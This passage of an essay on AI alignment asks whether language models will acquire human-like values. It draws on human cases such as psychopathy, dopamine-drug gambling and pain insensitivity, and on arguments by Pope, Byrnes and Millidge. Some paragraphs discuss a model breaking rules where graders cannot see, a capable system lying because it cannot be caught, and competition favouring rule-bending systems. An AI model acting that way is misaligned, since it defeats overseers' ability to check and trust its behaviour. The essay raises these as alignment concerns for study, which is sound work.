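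Psychopathy is the best evidence that being able to predict what others will call wrong isn't enough to make a person care about it. It fits Byrnes's account well, but it doesn't show that a reward is missing. In 2013 Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues showed offenders films of hands hurting or caressing each other. Those with psychopathy had weaker brain responses than other people, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to empathise. They may therefore be able to empathise but seldom do so. Byrnes lists inattention as one of five ways Sympathy Reward can fail. People with and without these traits also differ in upbringing, and a commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argued that many psychopaths learned antisocial behaviour in abusive homes where kindness brought no benefit.

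**Dopamine drugs.** Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate the brain's dopamine receptors. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients in 2010. Among those on these drugs, 17% had a problem with compulsive gambling, buying, sex or eating, compared with 7% of those not on them. Some had never gambled before, and the urge often fades when they stop taking the drug. The patient's culture and general knowledge haven't changed, so a change in the brain's reward system can evidently create a strong disposition by itself.

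Whether compulsive gambling is a value depends on how we define "value". Sotala distinguishes wanting from liking, which depend on separate processes in the brain, and thinks our important values are the things we like. Many of these patients want to gamble and hate that they do. Culture supplied both the casino and the belief that gambling away the family's savings is wrong. The drugs seem to leave that belief unchanged, along with much of the person's outlook.

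A few children are born unable to feel pain. They hear the same warnings as other children, but many still injure themselves repeatedly, so knowing that burns are harmful protects people less well than finding burns unpleasant.

The condition also tests Millidge's explanation of empathy, since a person who has never felt pain has no bad feeling about it to extend to other people's pain. In 2006 Danziger, Prkachin and Willer asked twelve such patients to judge other people's pain. The patients underestimated it when they had only a description of an injury or a film without the victim's face or voice, but they recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did. This suggests that concern for others doesn't require having felt the same thing, which favours Byrnes's idea of a separate response to other people. Millidge could answer that the patients have felt fear and grief, and that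 a face in pain resembles a face in distress. The patients were also judging pain, and a person can judge how much something hurts without caring about it.

The six cases suggest to me that prediction supplies most of the content of human values, such as what counts as generous or sacred, and that reward strongly influences whether a person acts on those values. Only the last three cases change a person's responses or rewards without changing the culture, and all three involve either a small number of unusual people or people who are ill.

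### From humans to language models

Pope's hope that AI systems will acquire human-like values rests partly on how similar their training is to human learning. The simplest version of the argument has three premises:

1. People get their values mainly from prediction.
2. Language models learn from prediction and reinforcement in about the same proportion as people.
3. Learners with similar proportions end up with similar values.

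Pope's own argument is more careful. He compares two ways to reproduce a painting. A camera captures its appearance very accurately, but a painter who copies it by hand may also reproduce properties nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. Since we don't fully understand human values, he thinks the safest way to reproduce them is to repeat the process that created them, which requires more than matching one ratio.

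The natural experiments support the claim that people get the content of their values mainly from prediction, but not the claim that prediction is the main reason people care about those values. Learning from prediction and learning from reward may both be necessary for a person to have recognisable human values. If so, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them, as with the stages of model training.

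The claim that "language models learn in about the same proportion" as humans is true only in the loose sense that prediction supplies most of the information in both cases. The proportion depends on the measure. Reinforcement took 3.5% of the chip time for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but nobody can calculate a corresponding figure for a brain. We can compare shares of information, though only roughly. When both kinds of human learning are measured on similar assumptions, reinforcement's share is between 0.001% and 3%. For R1-Zero it was at most 0.00006%, less than a sixteenth of the lowest human figure. The proportion also varies greatly between models, and developers keep changing it.

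Even if prediction and reward contributed in the same proportions to a child and a language model, the timing would differ. Reward influences a child from birth, but it usually influences a language model only after pretraining. This could affect which concepts the learner forms. Sotala cites DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which learned from reward throughout its training. It formed similar internal representations of game positions with similar expected scores, even when they looked different on the screen. A model in pretraining instead groups things by what helps it predict text.

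Pope recognises the difference in timing and thinks developers can reduce it. He points to work at Anthropic that brought human preferences into pretraining, which he considers closer to how the brain learns. The concepts in human text also come from writers whose learning included reward from birth, so a model may acquire those concepts second-hand.

The weakest premise is that similar proportions of prediction and reinforcement produce similar values. A program trained to win at Go and one trained to lose could have the same design and the same amounts of prediction and reinforcement, but they would have opposite preferences. People with strong psychopathic traits presumably also learn from prediction and reward in roughly the usual proportion. OpenAI changed language models' results on many alignment tests by replacing 5% of the reinforcement data while keeping the total amount the same.

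What a system is rewarded for matters at least as much as how many rewards it gets. Human rewards come from inside the body and include food, pain, sympathy and approval. A language model's rewards come from its developers' graders, which usually score only what the model visibly does. Byrnes stresses that such a system loses no reward if it breaks a rule without getting caught, whereas a person may still feel bad about it.

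Giving a model human drives might not solve the problem either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes points out that these drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. He also writes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a far more capable system might know that nobody could ever catch it. On the other hand, people also try to live up to Jesus or a favourite cartoon character, whom they can't deceive or manipulate into approving of them. Byrnes went back and forth on whether the problem is real, so he presents these points as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

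### The best reply for the optimists

Optimists can give up the claim about proportions and still have a good argument. Human writing records the results of human drives as well as human culture, including how people respond to cruelty, gratitude and betrayal. To predict this writing well, a model has to represent human values in some form. Reinforcement then only needs to select those values, which might take very few bits, rather than create them as human rewards such as hunger and affection do.

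Millidge adds that a model can learn from what people write about right and wrong instead of from how they behave. The morals people write down are often better than their conduct, and a model has no hunger or sex drive to compete with them. This advantage is limited because human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a developer's graders can create new incentives to act badly.

When a pretrained language model predicts that a kind character would offer help, it writes the offer, so it doesn't need a separate reward to turn knowledge of kindness into kind actions. A person, by contrast, can predict that a kind neighbour would offer help without offering any. This difference weakens the objection that a model might resemble a psychopath, who knows what people value but doesn't care. But the model still has to predict a kind character rather than a cruel one.

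Byrnes largely accepts this for current models, though he expects the effect to weaken as reinforcement grows. In his reply to Millidge, he also worried that a future kind of AI may not learn by imitation at all, and that competition will favour systems that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules.

The strongest case for optimism therefore depends on a difference between models and people. The human evidence suggests that people can know about values without caring about them. We can't use it to estimate how much reinforcement would cause this in a language model, because no human starts out by doing whatever they predict someone else would do.
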